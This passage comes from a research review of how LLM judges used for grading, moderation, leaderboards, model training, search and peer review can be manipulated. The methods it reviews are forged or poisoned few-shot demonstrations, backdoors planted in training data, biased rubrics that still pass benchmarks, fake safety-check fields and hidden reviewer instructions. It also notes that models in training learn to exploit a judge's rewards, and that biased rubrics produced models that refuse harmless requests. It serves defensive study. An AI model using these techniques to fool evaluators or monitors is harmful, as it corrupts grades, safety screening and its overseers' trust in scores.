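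Li, Filippov and colleagues argue that the number of forged examples matters more than their quality, because it takes many fabricated gradings to shift a grader's behaviour. All their results come from one set of 32 examples. They chose that number to balance the attack's effect against the resources it needs, and to fit the shorter inputs that small open models accept. They may have tried other numbers, but they don't report how 32 examples compare with 4 or 100, or how good forgeries compare with poor ones.

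The experiment shows that poor forgeries can work. The only forged example the researchers print gives a blank answer 2 points and labels this a full score, although every scale the study lists runs to 3 or 4. A set that included this example still raised about two thirds of the scores. Better forgeries might have raised more of them, or eight might have worked as well as 32.

In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker fills a prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. Anil and colleagues (2024) found that the effect of these examples grows with their number, roughly following a power law. An attacker may need fewer examples to make an LLM judge grade generously, because a jailbreak has to overcome the model's training to refuse harmful requests, while generous grading doesn't conflict with any such training.

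### One example or many?

The best evidence against the quantity claim comes from text classifiers. He, Huang and colleagues needed only one forged example for their Template attack, and adding more had little effect. The extra examples were harmless texts with correct labels, so they lengthened the forgery without adding false evidence about the standard. Moving the harmful text from the start of the forged examples to the middle also made little difference in most cases.

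The two mechanisms described earlier could reconcile these results with the claim about graders. In boundary confusion, the model either mistakes the harmful text for an old example or it doesn't, so more examples add little once it has made the mistake. Shifting a standard is more gradual. In the toy case of the strict and lenient graders, the grade changed only after the third over-generous example. So the classifier attack might need one example because it only redirects the model, while the grading attack might need many because it has to change the model's standard for a good answer.

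Judges don't fit this explanation very well, because single examples have shifted their scores too. In tests by Li, Dou and colleagues, one reference answer marked as worth 5 points changed more than a third of the scores, though the answer's text may have had more effect than its mark. Ahmad and colleagues ran their video-question judge with a single example and repeated the test with five different ones. On NExT-QA, the judge accepted between 53 and 71 per cent of answers depending on the example, compared with 55 per cent without one. On MSVD-QA, it accepted between 65 and 79 per cent, compared with 78 per cent without an example, so some examples seemed to make it stricter.

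Some of that variation may come from the model that wrote the answers, which saw the same examples as the judge. Ahmad and colleagues think that examples with long answers led it to write longer ones, which suited NExT-QA but not MSVD-QA. Even so, the results show that testing a single example can be misleading. The first example they drew raised acceptance on NExT-QA by 16 points, but the average rise over all five was 6 points, which was not statistically significant.

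The 32 forged examples in the Michigan State experiment may have worked partly through boundary confusion. If so, one or two could have produced much of the gain. *GradingAttack* varied the number of examples, but its attacker wanted to flip verdicts in either direction, so its results are of little use for estimating how many it takes to raise a score.

### How the effect grows

The simplest version of the hidden-task account predicts that every example multiplies the odds of a standard by the same factor. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) loosens this assumption. A real example contains many tokens, and a model might learn more or less from it than one full step, so the law multiplies the number of examples, n, by a fitted efficiency coefficient, K. Applied to the toy case, where the odds start at 1 to 19 and each over-generous example triples them, this gives

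odds of "lenient" = (1/19) · 3^(Kn)

"Lenient" becomes more likely than not after three examples when K = 1, six when K = ½, and two when K = 2. Every example has the same discount here, whereas later examples count for less in the formula of Bigelow and colleagues.

The original law fits K to a model's overall behaviour, but the same reasoning can apply to individual examples, where quality could substitute for quantity. Suppose a forged example is ambiguous, only 1.5 times as likely under the lenient standard as under the strict one. An attacker would then need eight of them to make "lenient" the more likely standard. Two would be enough if each were 10 times as likely, and one would be enough if it were 20 times as likely. On this account, the effect depends on number and quality together, so it makes little sense to ask which matters more.

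Real effects also level off. The formula only partly allows for this, because the odds can keep growing after the probability has almost reached 1. He, Huang and colleagues saw this pattern when they attacked classifiers with repeated claims that a text was harmless. One claim at the end of the text cut Llama's recall on illicit promotion by 61 points and four cut it by 79, but going beyond eight added very little. Surrounding a harmful text with harmless ones worked better as their number rose to 16, after which the effect stopped growing or shrank. Neither attack used forged examples, though, so the exact numbers may not apply to them.

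### How many genuine examples help?

The number of genuine examples affects security as well as accuracy. When an operator uses only a few, each one has a large influence on the judge. Using hundreds gives the operator more to check and more opportunities for a bad example to be included.

*Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest test on a grader. GPT-4o graded 152 students' answers to each of two biology questions, deciding separately whether an answer contained each of ten required ideas. The prompt included 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 examples for each idea, half of which contained it. Results were similar with six to ten examples, but worse with four on one of the questions. With only two, the model disagreed with an expert on an average of three or more of the ten ideas when it graded answers that contained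 four to six of them.

Very good and very bad answers were much easier for GPT-4o to judge. With any number of examples, it usually misjudged less than one idea in answers that contained all ten or none. A second human expert agreed with the first about equally well across the range, so middling answers are not harder for everyone. The judge seems to depend on its examples most when an answer is partly right, so tampered examples would probably have the most influence on those answers. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues did not test this, because they used only honest examples.

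With longer texts, one example may be enough. Kubesch, Huber and Havas (2026), in *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models*, had Llama 3.3 70B grade 101 school-leaving exams from 1 (best) to 5 (fail). With no graded texts in the prompt, 21 per cent of its final grades matched the human ones, about the rate expected from guessing. The match rate rose to 31 per cent with the graded text most similar to the exam, and was 28 per cent with the four or seven most similar. The three-point difference is about three exams, so the safest conclusion is that the additional texts didn't help. The grader was also poor in every version.

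Classifiers can benefit from more examples. He, Huang and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with 0 to 128 genuine examples. Accuracy generally rose until there were about 16 to 32 examples, then stopped improving. False alarms also became less common, especially in detecting illicit promotion. The much larger DeepSeek V3.1 did best with no examples, perhaps because it already had enough knowledge of the tasks. Yet Llama 3.1 8B with 32 examples matched or beat DeepSeek's reported accuracy in all three tasks, so examples can compensate for a large difference in model size.

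| Study | Task and model | Genuine examples tried | Where more stopped helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurin Schleifer and colleagues | Grading biology answers, GPT-4o | 2 to 10 per idea | About 6 |
| Kubesch and colleagues | Grading essays, Llama 3.3 70B | 0, 1, 4 or 7 similar texts | 1 |
| Song and colleagues | Rating maths answers, GPT-4o (consistency only) | 0 to 512 | By 256 |
| He, Huang and colleagues | Classifying texts, three small models | 0 to 128 | 16 to 32 |
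| He, Huang and colleagues | Classifying texts, DeepSeek V3.1 | None to many | 0 |

If strong judges turn out to resemble DeepSeek, their operators could do without examples, leaving no example pool to poison. Attackers could still put forged examples in their submissions.

### Does the number or the share of bad examples matter?

In the toy case, the outcome depends on how many more over-generous examples than strict ones the prompt contains, because each strict example cancels one over-generous one. Neither the number of bad examples nor their share of the prompt determines the outcome by itself.

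| Over-generous examples | Strict examples | Share over-generous | Surplus | Probability of "lenient" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 75% | 2 | 32% |
| 6 | 2 | 75% | 4 | 81% |
| 12 | 4 | 75% | 8 | Over 99% |
| 6 | 0 | 100% | 6 | 97% |
| 6 | 6 | 50% | 0 | 5% |

Results differ widely among the first three rows, which have the same share of bad examples, and among the three rows with six bad examples. So for a fixed share of bad examples, a long prompt is worse than a short one.

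Genuine examples counteract bad ones only if they are relevant to the point in dispute. In the sample prompt, C1 is a complete answer with full marks and C3 is a wrong answer with none. A strict teacher and a lenient one would both give those scores, so neither example would protect the judge against a forged example of lenient grading. An operator could add fifty such easy examples and gain almost no protection. C2 would help more, because it shows how the teacher grades an incomplete answer.

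If a judge instead looks up similar cases and copies their scores, as in the circuit that Gao and Gao traced, the grade depends on the share of bad examples among those that resemble the submission. Three bad examples among a hundred could then decide the grade if they were the only close matches.

The evidence from judges doesn't show whether the number of accepted examples matters or their share. Ahmad and colleagues used four examples in every prompt, so the jump in the acceptance rate with the third accepted example could reflect either. Their results do suggest that the effect is not proportional. Across the four sets of examples, the share of accepted examples correlated with the acceptance rate on NExT-QA at 0.76, but without the set that had three accepted examples, the correlation was −0.99.

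For classifiers, one honest example can make a large difference, as it did in Liu's experiments with base models. But 32 honest examples did nothing to stop the Template attack by He, Huang and colleagues. Honest examples show the model the right standard, which doesn't help if it is scoring the wrong text.

The effect of dilution also depends on how the operator picks examples. If they are picked at random, adding 900 genuine answers to the earlier pool of 100 would cut the share of prompts that contain the altered answer from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. If the system instead retrieves the examples closest to the submission, the added answers help only when they resemble the submission more closely than the altered one does.

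### Why training is different

When attackers poison training data, the number of bad samples seems to matter much more than their share. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The training text included 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 made the backdoor work at every model size, even though the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text.

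The same pattern appeared in smaller experiments, including one where the trigger made a model switch from English to German and one where it made a fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests. Training on clean data after the poisoning offers some protection, since it slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

A likely reason for the near-constant number is that clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so it doesn't train the model to unlearn its response to the trigger. For the same reason, honest examples should not dilute a backdoor in a judge's prompt.

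The figure of 250 doesn't apply to prompts. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model must take a certain number of training steps on poisoned data before it learns the backdoor. A prompt involves no training steps, and a few examples can take effect immediately, as they did in ICLAttack.

### Wrong scores

Models tolerate a fair amount of random error in their examples. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth had Llama-2-70B classify film reviews while they replaced a growing share of the example labels with random ones. Its accuracy held fairly steady until 60 per cent of the labels were random. A random label is right half the time in this two-class task, so only about 30 per cent of the labels were wrong at that point.

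The probability the model gave to the correct answers was more fragile than its accuracy, and fell clearly when only 20 per cent of the labels were random, or about 10 per cent wrong. Such a drop does not change the verdict on an easy review, because the right answer remains the most probable, but a small change in probability can decide the grade of an answer that lies between a 2 and a 3. Grading may therefore be more sensitive to bad labels than these accuracy figures suggest.

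Adding examples doesn't seem to make random errors more harmful. In the older models that Min and colleagues tested, random labels lowered performance by only 0.8 to 1.6 per cent compared with correct ones, whatever the number of examples. Even when every label was wrong, the examples kept between 92 and 100 per cent of their benefit in three of the set-ups, although the loss was much larger in another, described earlier. Random errors may partly cancel out, while errors that all favour the student would accumulate with every example. None of these experiments measured the effect of deliberate one-point errors in a judge's examples, which an attacker would most likely use.

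### Reasons

A written reason gives an example more ways to influence a judge, but no experiment on judges compares plausible reasons with implausible ones. Song and colleagues always added or removed ratings and reasons together, so their results can't show which of the two made the judge more consistent.

Evidence from other tasks suggests that the reasons given in examples matter more when the task is harder. BadChain depended on a false reasoning step, and the attack by Liu, Zhou and colleagues on models that write programs depended on careful rewording. Grading is probably harder than simple classification but easier than those tasks. An attacker may not need a false reason to mislead a judge that only marks answers right or wrong, but a reason that reinterprets the rubric might have more effect on a judge that applies a detailed one.

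### Similarity

Kubesch and colleagues found that retrieving similar texts helped their essay grader when the system supplied those texts as background. It failed when the model instead had to guess each example's grade and then see the correct one before moving on to the next. Similar texts that were very good or very bad often pulled the model's grades towards those of the most recent examples. A fixed set of one excellent, one average and one failed exam gave steadier results.

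Similarity also helps an attacker get an example into the prompt. *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation* (2024) points out that common selection methods compare only the examples' inputs and assume that their annotations are clean, so altering an example's score doesn't make it less likely to be selected. If the grader uses only the closest match, as in the best version of the essay test, one altered example could be its only evidence about the standard.

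### Order

Examples near the end of a prompt often have more influence than those near the start. When Kubesch and colleagues showed the essay grader one exam for each grade, it graded too harshly if the exams ran from best to worst and too generously if they ran from worst to best. Mixed orders did worse on very good and very bad exams. These were trial runs with a weak grader, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Liu found a similar pattern, in which one correct label restored a classifier's accuracy only if it came last.

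Anyone who can reorder the examples could therefore shift the scores without changing the examples' text or marks. Forged examples in a submission have an advantage because the submission usually comes after the operator's own examples. He, Huang and colleagues likewise found that false claims generally worked better at the end of a text than at the beginning. The later position might not help much in the Michigan State prompt, where a reference answer and the rubric followed the student's answer.

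### Coverage of the score range

If every example shows a high score, the judge may learn to treat high scores as normal. This was true of the forged examples in the Michigan State experiment and, to a lesser degree, of the genuine set with three acceptances that Ahmad and colleagues used. Operators can create such a set by accident, because people tend to choose good answers as examples.

Covering more of the grade range doesn't always help. In the guess-and-correct format, the essay grader agreed with humans better after three exams graded 1, 3 and 5 (quadratic weighted kappa of 0.40) than after five exams that covered every grade (0.25). With no examples, it scored 0.29. The longer prompt or the particular texts could explain the drop from three exams to five as well as the wider coverage could. When the examples served as background instead, the fixed set of best, average and worst exams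 reached 0.46, about the same as the single most similar exam at 0.48.

Li, Dou and colleagues recommend that an operator who uses only one marked answer choose one with full marks. This is compatible with the danger of showing only high scores, because a reference answer is written to be correct and so shows the judge what full marks require. An example marked too generously instead shows the judge that a weaker answer can earn full marks.

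Using several examples makes the judge less sensitive to which ones are chosen. The NExT-QA judge's acceptance rate varied by 18 points with one example but by only about 4 points across the sets of four, excluding the set with three acceptances. An attacker who can only choose among genuine examples would therefore have little influence over the acceptance rate if the set's verdicts had to be balanced.

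### Good enough to work, good enough to pass inspection

An example that works on a judge may look absurd to a person. A teacher would immediately spot the blank answer with full marks, but may never see it if software passes submissions straight to the grader. The forgery then only has to get past automatic checks. One of the guard models that Li, Filippov and colleagues tested missed almost all the forged examples, although it caught nearly all the handwritten commands.

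An example in the pool has to pass a stricter inspection, because teachers may read it, recheck its score or compare it with the rubric. Poisoning that involves no false scores, such as ICLPoison or an unbalanced selection of genuine examples, could pass all of these checks.

A less conspicuous example isn't always a weaker one. Suppose someone adds the answer "The metal one just pulls the heat out of you quicker. They're the same temperature really" to the sample prompt with 3 points. A generous teacher could defend the score, so a reviewer would probably let it stand, yet it is the kind of example that would lead the judge to give full marks for vague wording. A reviewer would easily spot 3 points for "Metal is just a colder material than wood", and that example might have less effect on where the judge draws the line between a 2 and a 3, since neither a strict nor a lenient teacher would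 give that score.

The table separates what researchers have measured from what remains an argument.

| Factor | Measured on judges | Measured elsewhere | Only argued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of forged examples | 32 raise scores, with no other number for comparison (Li, Filippov and colleagues) | One or two are enough to fool a classifier (He, Huang and colleagues) | Quantity matters more than quality |
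| A single marked example | It can change many scores (Li, Dou and colleagues; Ahmad and colleagues) | One correct label in last place can restore a classifier's accuracy (Liu) | One forged example would move a grader nearly as far as 32 |
| Share of bad examples | Three accepted examples out of four raise acceptance (Ahmad and colleagues) | Classifiers tolerate many random labels (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth); in training, number matters more than share (Souly and colleagues) | The surplus of lenient over strict examples decides |
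| Wrong scores | No direct test | Random labels often do little harm (Min and colleagues) | One-point errors in the same direction add up |
| Reasons | No test that separates them from scores | False steps mislead models that solve problems (BadChain) | A false reason can change how a judge reads its rubric |
| Similarity | Mixed results with honest examples (Kubesch and colleagues) | Selection often ignores the label (*On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation*) | An attacker can write an example to match chosen submissions |
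| Order | Late examples pull grades towards them (Kubesch and colleagues) | The last label can outweigh the others (Liu) | Forged examples gain from coming after genuine ones |
| Coverage of the range | Three grades worked better than five in one format (Kubesch and colleagues) | Identical labels cause the largest errors (Liu) | A run of top marks is worse than the same number mixed with low ones |
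| Passing human inspection | No test | Harmful examples can keep correct labels (ICLPoison) | Borderline scores are both hard to spot and effective |

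## Are judges used for leaderboards, moderation, search and model training exposed too?

Yes, but of these four settings, researchers have tested forged demonstrations only in moderation. For the others, the evidence comes from related attacks, such as poisoned training data, altered rubrics and planted instructions. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey, lists "context bias", in which examples in the prompt can sway the verdict, among the general faults of LLM judges.

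The table ranks the settings by how closely the evidence relates to tampered demonstrations, closest first. Many of these judges have no demonstrations, so the third column lists who would normally supply them.

| Setting | Who writes the submission | Who would supply demonstrations | What an attacker gains | Who might notice | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation and safety scoring | Someone posting a text, or an AI model under test | The platform, or the researchers running the test | Harmful text gets through, or a published score changes | Users who see the text, readers who recheck the verdicts | Forged demonstrations, tested on text classifiers |
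| Leaderboards | A competing AI model | The leaderboard's operator | A higher rank | Rivals, disappointed users | Poisoned training examples, unbalanced sets of genuine demonstrations |
| Model training | The model in training | The developer | A lasting change in the new model | Perhaps no one until people use the model | Altered rubrics |
| Search | Website owners | The search company | More visitors | Searchers, though they can't see the cause | Planted instructions and stray sentences |
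| Peer review | The paper's authors | Usually no one | Acceptance | Reviewers and editors who inspect the file | Planted instructions and rewording, with real cases |
| Hiring | Applicants | The employer or its software supplier | An interview | Interviewers | A count of hidden instructions |

### Moderation and safety scoring

A platform that moderates posts by prompting an LLM with a few labelled examples uses the kind of classifier that He, Huang and colleagues defeated with one forged example. Someone who posts harmful text also risks less than a student, because they can often try again after a failed attempt.

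*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested related attacks on newer judges. It compared five general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, with the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 and with Jev, a commercial judge that answers preset questions with probabilities instead of text. One attack added fake results from earlier safety checks to phishing emails. Of the emails that each judge had flagged without the attack, GPT-6 Astra let 33 per cent through, Jev 29 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 28 per cent. Three GLM models let 8 to 11 per cent through, which may be mostly noise, because the general-purpose judges changed 4 to 9 per cent of their verdicts when they saw the same input again.

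A fake check result and a forged demonstration are both false evidence, although the first gives a verdict on the email itself and the second on some other text. False evidence seems to have been what got emails past Jev. Fake fields that stated a verdict, such as a passed spam check, got 10 to 24 per cent of the flagged emails through, compared with 3 to 5 per cent for fields that only claimed an administrator's approval or imitated a system message.

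The same kinds of forgery never worked on Jev when it screened requests for harmful content. Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that Jev resists attacks when it has a clear rule to check and is more exposed when it must weigh many cues together, as with phishing. Grading a half-right answer is more like detecting phishing than checking a clear rule, so forged evidence may work better there too, but the researchers did not test grading.

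The largest effect came from adding a sentence that described the email as a training example, not a real attack. Llama Guard 3 had caught only 52 of the 100 phishing emails without the sentence, and with it missed 62 per cent of those, or about 32 emails. The same sentence got at most 28 per cent of flagged emails past the general-purpose models and had no effect on Jev.

Researchers also use judges to measure how often jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce harmful content, succeed. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared a purpose-built classifier and three small LLM judges with human verdicts on 596 model responses. Gao measured each judge's recall and its precision, which is the share of its "harmful" verdicts that are right. Gao's figures imply that people judged about 45 per cent of the responses harmful. Multiplying that share by recall and dividing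 by precision gives the success rate that each judge would have reported:

| Judge | Recall | Precision | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 81% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 94% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 89% | 3% |

The same responses could therefore receive a success rate of 53 per cent or 3 per cent, depending only on the judge. Adding one sentence of refusal before the harmful text also misled the LLM judges easily, reversing 39 to 88 per cent of their correct "harmful" verdicts. Two people checked 80 of the responses that had fooled a judge in this or a similar way, and all 80 were still harmful. The 88 per cent figure comes from only 16 responses, and larger judges might do better.

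Gao's judges had no few-shot examples. A few examples of harmful responses might improve their recall, but the people who write such examples often have an interest in the result. Researchers presenting an attack want a high success rate, while those presenting a defence want a low one. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* used a judge with worked examples to decide whether its own attack had succeeded. The paper includes the judge's prompt and reports a manual check of 150 verdicts, which found 98 per cent of them correct. Without the prompt and the manual check, readers could not have told whether the examples favoured the attack.

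### Leaderboards

Some leaderboards use an LLM judge to score AI models' answers to a set of questions, then rank the models by score. Ahmad and colleagues tested a video-question judge that did similar work, so the mix of genuine demonstrations could probably distort leaderboard scores too. But a developer who wants to cheat needs the judge to favour one model. A backdoor in the judge can do this if the developer trains that model to put the trigger in every answer.

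*BadJudge* tested such a backdoor, planted in the judge's training data rather than its prompt. The researchers trained Mistral-7B to score answers from 1 to 5 and poisoned 10 per cent of its roughly 100,000 training examples. They also trained a second model, in the role of the cheating competitor, to use the trigger in all its answers to 80 questions. The trigger was a rare word, a writing style or a type of sentence structure.

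They defined three levels of access. The table shows the competitor's average score before and after the poisoning.

| Access | Who might have it | What the attacker controls | Rare word | Style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Someone whose web pages end up in the training data | Texts | 1.31 → 2.33 | 1.55 → 1.24 | 1.39 → 1.34 |
| Partial | A dishonest annotator | Texts and scores | 1.35 → 2.96 | 2.38 → 4.62 | 1.38 → 1.70 |
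| Full | An insider, or the supplier of a poisoned model | Texts, scores and the choice of examples to poison | 1.51 → 4.90 | 1.77 → 4.00 | 1.77 → 4.71 |

With minimal access, the attacker could only add the trigger to answers that already deserved full marks. The rare-word trigger raised the competitor's average score by about a point, while the other two triggers slightly lowered it. With full access, the attacker added the trigger only to weaker answers and changed their scores to 5. Only the trigger then explained the high scores, so the judge learned to rely on it.

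The best-known result also assumes full access. When the researchers poisoned 1 per cent of the training data, or about 1,000 examples, the competitor's average score rose from 1.4 to 4.6, and the competitor received the top score 81 per cent of the time. An annotator or website owner would probably need to poison more than 1 per cent for a similar effect.

The attack can also lower a rival's score, but only if the rival's model produces the trigger, for instance because its developers downloaded a poisoned add-on. When the attacker had partial or full access, the judge gave such a model the lowest score at least 95 per cent of the time, up from 64 to 81 per cent before the poisoning.

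An operator might not notice that the scoring judge had been poisoned. Before poisoning, it gave the same score as GPT-4o-mini on only 42.5 per cent of ordinary answers, and poisoning lowered this by an average of less than three points. The damage was easier to see in a judge that picked the better of two answers. With full access, the competitor's win rate against another model rose from 22.5 to 95 per cent, but the judge's agreement with GPT-4o-mini fell from 79 to 54 per cent. The researchers call this drop slight, but it should alarm an operator who checks the judge's agreement.

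They also attacked two other kinds of judge, again poisoning 10 per cent of the training data:

- **A guardrail model.** This small Llama model screens prompts for danger. With the trigger, it passed 83 per cent of unsafe prompts, compared with 45 per cent before the poisoning. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts did not change.
- **A search reranker.** A reranker reorders the results of a first search. This one put the poisoned document first for 97 per cent of 6,980 queries, compared with less than 1 per cent without the poisoning. It was built on BERT, an older type of language model that doesn't take demonstrations in a prompt.

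An attack can also work without a secret trigger. *BiasTrojan*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, used training data to strengthen judges' biases, such as deferring to authority or following the crowd. A few hundred biased examples were enough to distort judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The biases spread to new subjects and survived extensive further training. Anyone who knew of such a bias could exploit it, even if they hadn't poisoned the data, for instance by citing an invented authority.

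### Poison in the weights and poison in the prompt

The three levels of access in *BadJudge* roughly match those of the student, the teaching assistant and the person who selects examples for a grader's prompt. Putting the poison in the prompt instead of the weights still changes several things:

- **Amount.** Even the smallest attack in *BadJudge* used about 1,000 poisoned examples, while a prompt may hold only a handful of examples in all.
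- **Duration.** A backdoor in the weights lasts until someone retrains or replaces the model. Deleting a bad demonstration restores the judge immediately, although the scores it has already given remain wrong.
- **Reach.** Everyone who uses a poisoned model is exposed. A poisoned example pool affects only the operators who draw on it.
- **Visibility.** An operator can read every demonstration in a prompt, but nobody can find a backdoor by reading a model's weights.

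Honest demonstrations also did little to repair poisoned weights. *BadJudge* gave the fully poisoned judge five honest demonstrations with reasons. The competitor's share of top scores fell from 94 to 75 per cent, but its average score fell only from 4.90 to 4.65, and the judge's agreement with GPT-4o-mini on ordinary answers dropped from 45 to 25 per cent.

It is unclear whether poisoning works better in training data or in prompts. In *BadJudge*, adding a trigger to correctly scored training examples barely worked. ICLAttack did much the same to examples in the prompts of text classifiers and usually succeeded. The tasks, models and shares of poisoned examples differed, so this comparison doesn't show that prompts are more vulnerable, but it does suggest that an attack that fails in training data could still work in a prompt.

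### Model training

Developers often have a judge pick the better of two answers, then train a new model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. The model in training writes the answers being judged. Training reinforces whatever the judge rewards, so the model can learn to exploit the judge without any intent to cheat. TechTalks' *LLM-as-a-judge easily fooled by a single token, study finds* (2025) describes research in which small, meaningless inputs led judges to make wrong decisions. A model that happened to produce such an input, or something that looked like a graded example, could learn to repeat it.

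*Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) showed that small changes to the rubric in a judge's prompt can also bias the judge while it continues to pass its usual checks. The researchers used four pairs of datasets in which people had chosen the better of two answers. In each pair, one dataset was the benchmark on which a developer would check the judge, and the other was the target, on which the developer would use it without further checks. A language model repeatedly edited the rubric. The researchers kept only versions that did at least as well as the original on a sample of the benchmark, then chose the one that did worst on a sample of the target.

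The table shows how often the judge, Qwen3-14B, agreed with the human choice on data that had played no part in the search.

| Quality judged | Benchmark → target | Accuracy on benchmark | Accuracy on target | Loss on target, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | UltraFeedback → real user questions | 72.8% → 73.2% | 61.9% → 52.4% | 9.5 |
| Helpfulness | UltraFeedback → creative tasks | 72.8% → 72.1% | 59.1% → 54.5% | 4.6 |
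| Harmlessness | PKU-SafeRLHF → RMB | 68.6% → 70.6% | 82.6% → 54.7% | 27.9 |
| Harmlessness | Anthropic hh-rlhf → PKU-SafeRLHF | 67.4% → 69.1% | 69.8% → 62.7% | 7.1 |

Even the smaller losses matter, because the benchmark showed almost no sign of them. The largest loss by far, 27.9 points, left a judge that had been right on more than four fifths of the target data hardly better than chance. Ordinary overfitting of the rubric to the benchmark doesn't explain this result, because accuracy on the target rose slightly when the researchers improved the rubric for the same benchmark without trying to do harm.

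Reading the rubric would not have helped much either, because people and two language models tended to prefer the edited rubrics to the originals in blind comparisons. The researchers developed the edits on Qwen3-14B, but the edits also affected other judges. On the worst-affected target, Gemma-3-27B lost 22 points and DeepSeek-V3 lost 19.

Ding and colleagues then trained models on the judge's choices, using the first and last pairs in the table. They compared two versions of LLaMA-3-8B, one trained on choices made with the original rubric and one on choices made with the biased rubric. DeepSeek-V3 preferred the second version's answers in only 24 to 43 per cent of comparisons. DeepSeek-V3 had also edited the rubrics, so it was not fully independent, but separate scoring models gave similar results. Training with the biased rubric often left the models no better than before, and sometimes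 made them worse.

The harm extended beyond the target data. Even when the researchers trained and tested the models only on benchmark data, where the judge had kept its accuracy, the version trained with the biased rubric won 43 per cent of comparisons for helpfulness and 34 per cent for harmlessness. Two equally accurate judges can have different effects on training if one makes scattered mistakes and the other always errs in favour of refusing, because training with the second will make refusal a habit. Ding and colleagues describe one example in which a rubric that rated silence as the safest choice produced a model that refused harmless requests, and another in which a preference for brevity led to one-word answers.

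Nobody has repeated this experiment with demonstrations, but there are good reasons to expect a similar result. Operators check demonstrations the same way they check rubrics, by measuring accuracy on a set of human scores. An attacker also has many sets of demonstrations to choose from, since there are about 186 billion ways to pick eight examples from a pool of 100, ignoring order. Many of those sets would probably perform equally well on a benchmark but differently elsewhere. For instance, a demonstration that takes off a point for slang would make little difference on a benchmark of formal answers, but it would lower many scores in a class that writes informally.

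Demonstrations might have a smaller effect than a rubric, though. A rubric's rules apply to every submission, while a demonstration may mainly affect how the judge scores answers that resemble it. Ding and colleagues also found that a few good demonstrations hardly corrected a biased rubric, which suggests that the rubric has more influence when the two conflict. Demonstrations that include written reasons might have an effect closer to a rubric's than those that give only scores.

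Deleting a poisoned example from the prompt restores the judge, which is one of the few advantages of having the poison there. If demonstrations do behave like rubrics, training removes that advantage, because deleting the example doesn't undo what a model has already learned from the judge's choices.

### Search

Search companies can use LLMs to rerank results or score pages for relevance. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) reproduces a common reranking prompt, which contains instructions, the search query and numbered passages but no graded examples. A system that uses this prompt has no example pool to poison. A website could still include forged examples in its text, but the search studies described here tested other attacks.

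Planted instructions work very well on many rerankers. In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted an instruction into a passage telling the model to choose that passage. When GPT-4.1-mini compared two passages, the inserted instruction reversed its choice 99 per cent of the time. Larger models were generally more vulnerable, but the attack succeeded only about 3 per cent of the time on Flan-T5, an older model with a different architecture.

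They also measured the effect on a full list of results, using a score that is 1 for a perfect ranking. Llama-3.3-70B's score fell from 0.73 to as low as 0.07, while a simple keyword search scored 0.51. This was an extreme test, because every irrelevant passage contained the instruction, and one website owner would rarely control them all.

An attacker may be able to manipulate a relevance judge without giving it instructions. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, inserted a random, unrelated sentence into passages that were relevant to a query. On a relevance scale of 0 to 3, GPT-4o still gave 53 per cent of these passages a 3 and 98 per cent at least a 2. Most of each passage was still relevant, so these scores are partly defensible, but the same method could carry an advertisement or false claim into the top results. Stuffing irrelevant passages with words from the query,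 an old way to fool search engines, almost never worked on GPT-4o.

*Few-Shot Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models* describes an attack in which the examples go to the attacker's language model, not to the rankers. The researchers showed this model some misleading health documents and had it produce new ones, which outranked helpful documents about 90 per cent of the time.

### Peer review and hiring

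Peer review has the best-documented real cases, although none involves demonstrations. In July 2025, reporters found hidden instructions for AI reviewers in preprints by researchers at 14 institutions, according to Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*. The researcher Zhicheng Lin later identified 18 affected manuscripts. Some contained only a blunt command, but others included a detailed evaluation framework designed to look like genuine criteria and produce a favourable review. These frameworks were in effect forged rubrics, which are the closest any known case comes to forged demonstrations.

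Such text has also got past journals' checks. *‘Give this paper a good review’* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports on published papers that contain prompts for AI reviewers. The publisher Taylor & Francis retracted one paper after its authors confirmed that they had inserted hidden instructions, according to *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (Tomorrow's Publisher, 2026).

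Authors can also influence an AI reviewer without hiding anything, by rewording the abstract in ways an editor would struggle to tell from ordinary editing. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) reports that the strongest rewording method improved the AI review about 38 per cent of the time. On a 10-point scale, it raised ratings by 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. It took about five minutes and cost a dollar per paper. The success rate rose above 50 per cent for papers the AI had initially recommended rejecting, though some of those might have done better on a second review anyway.

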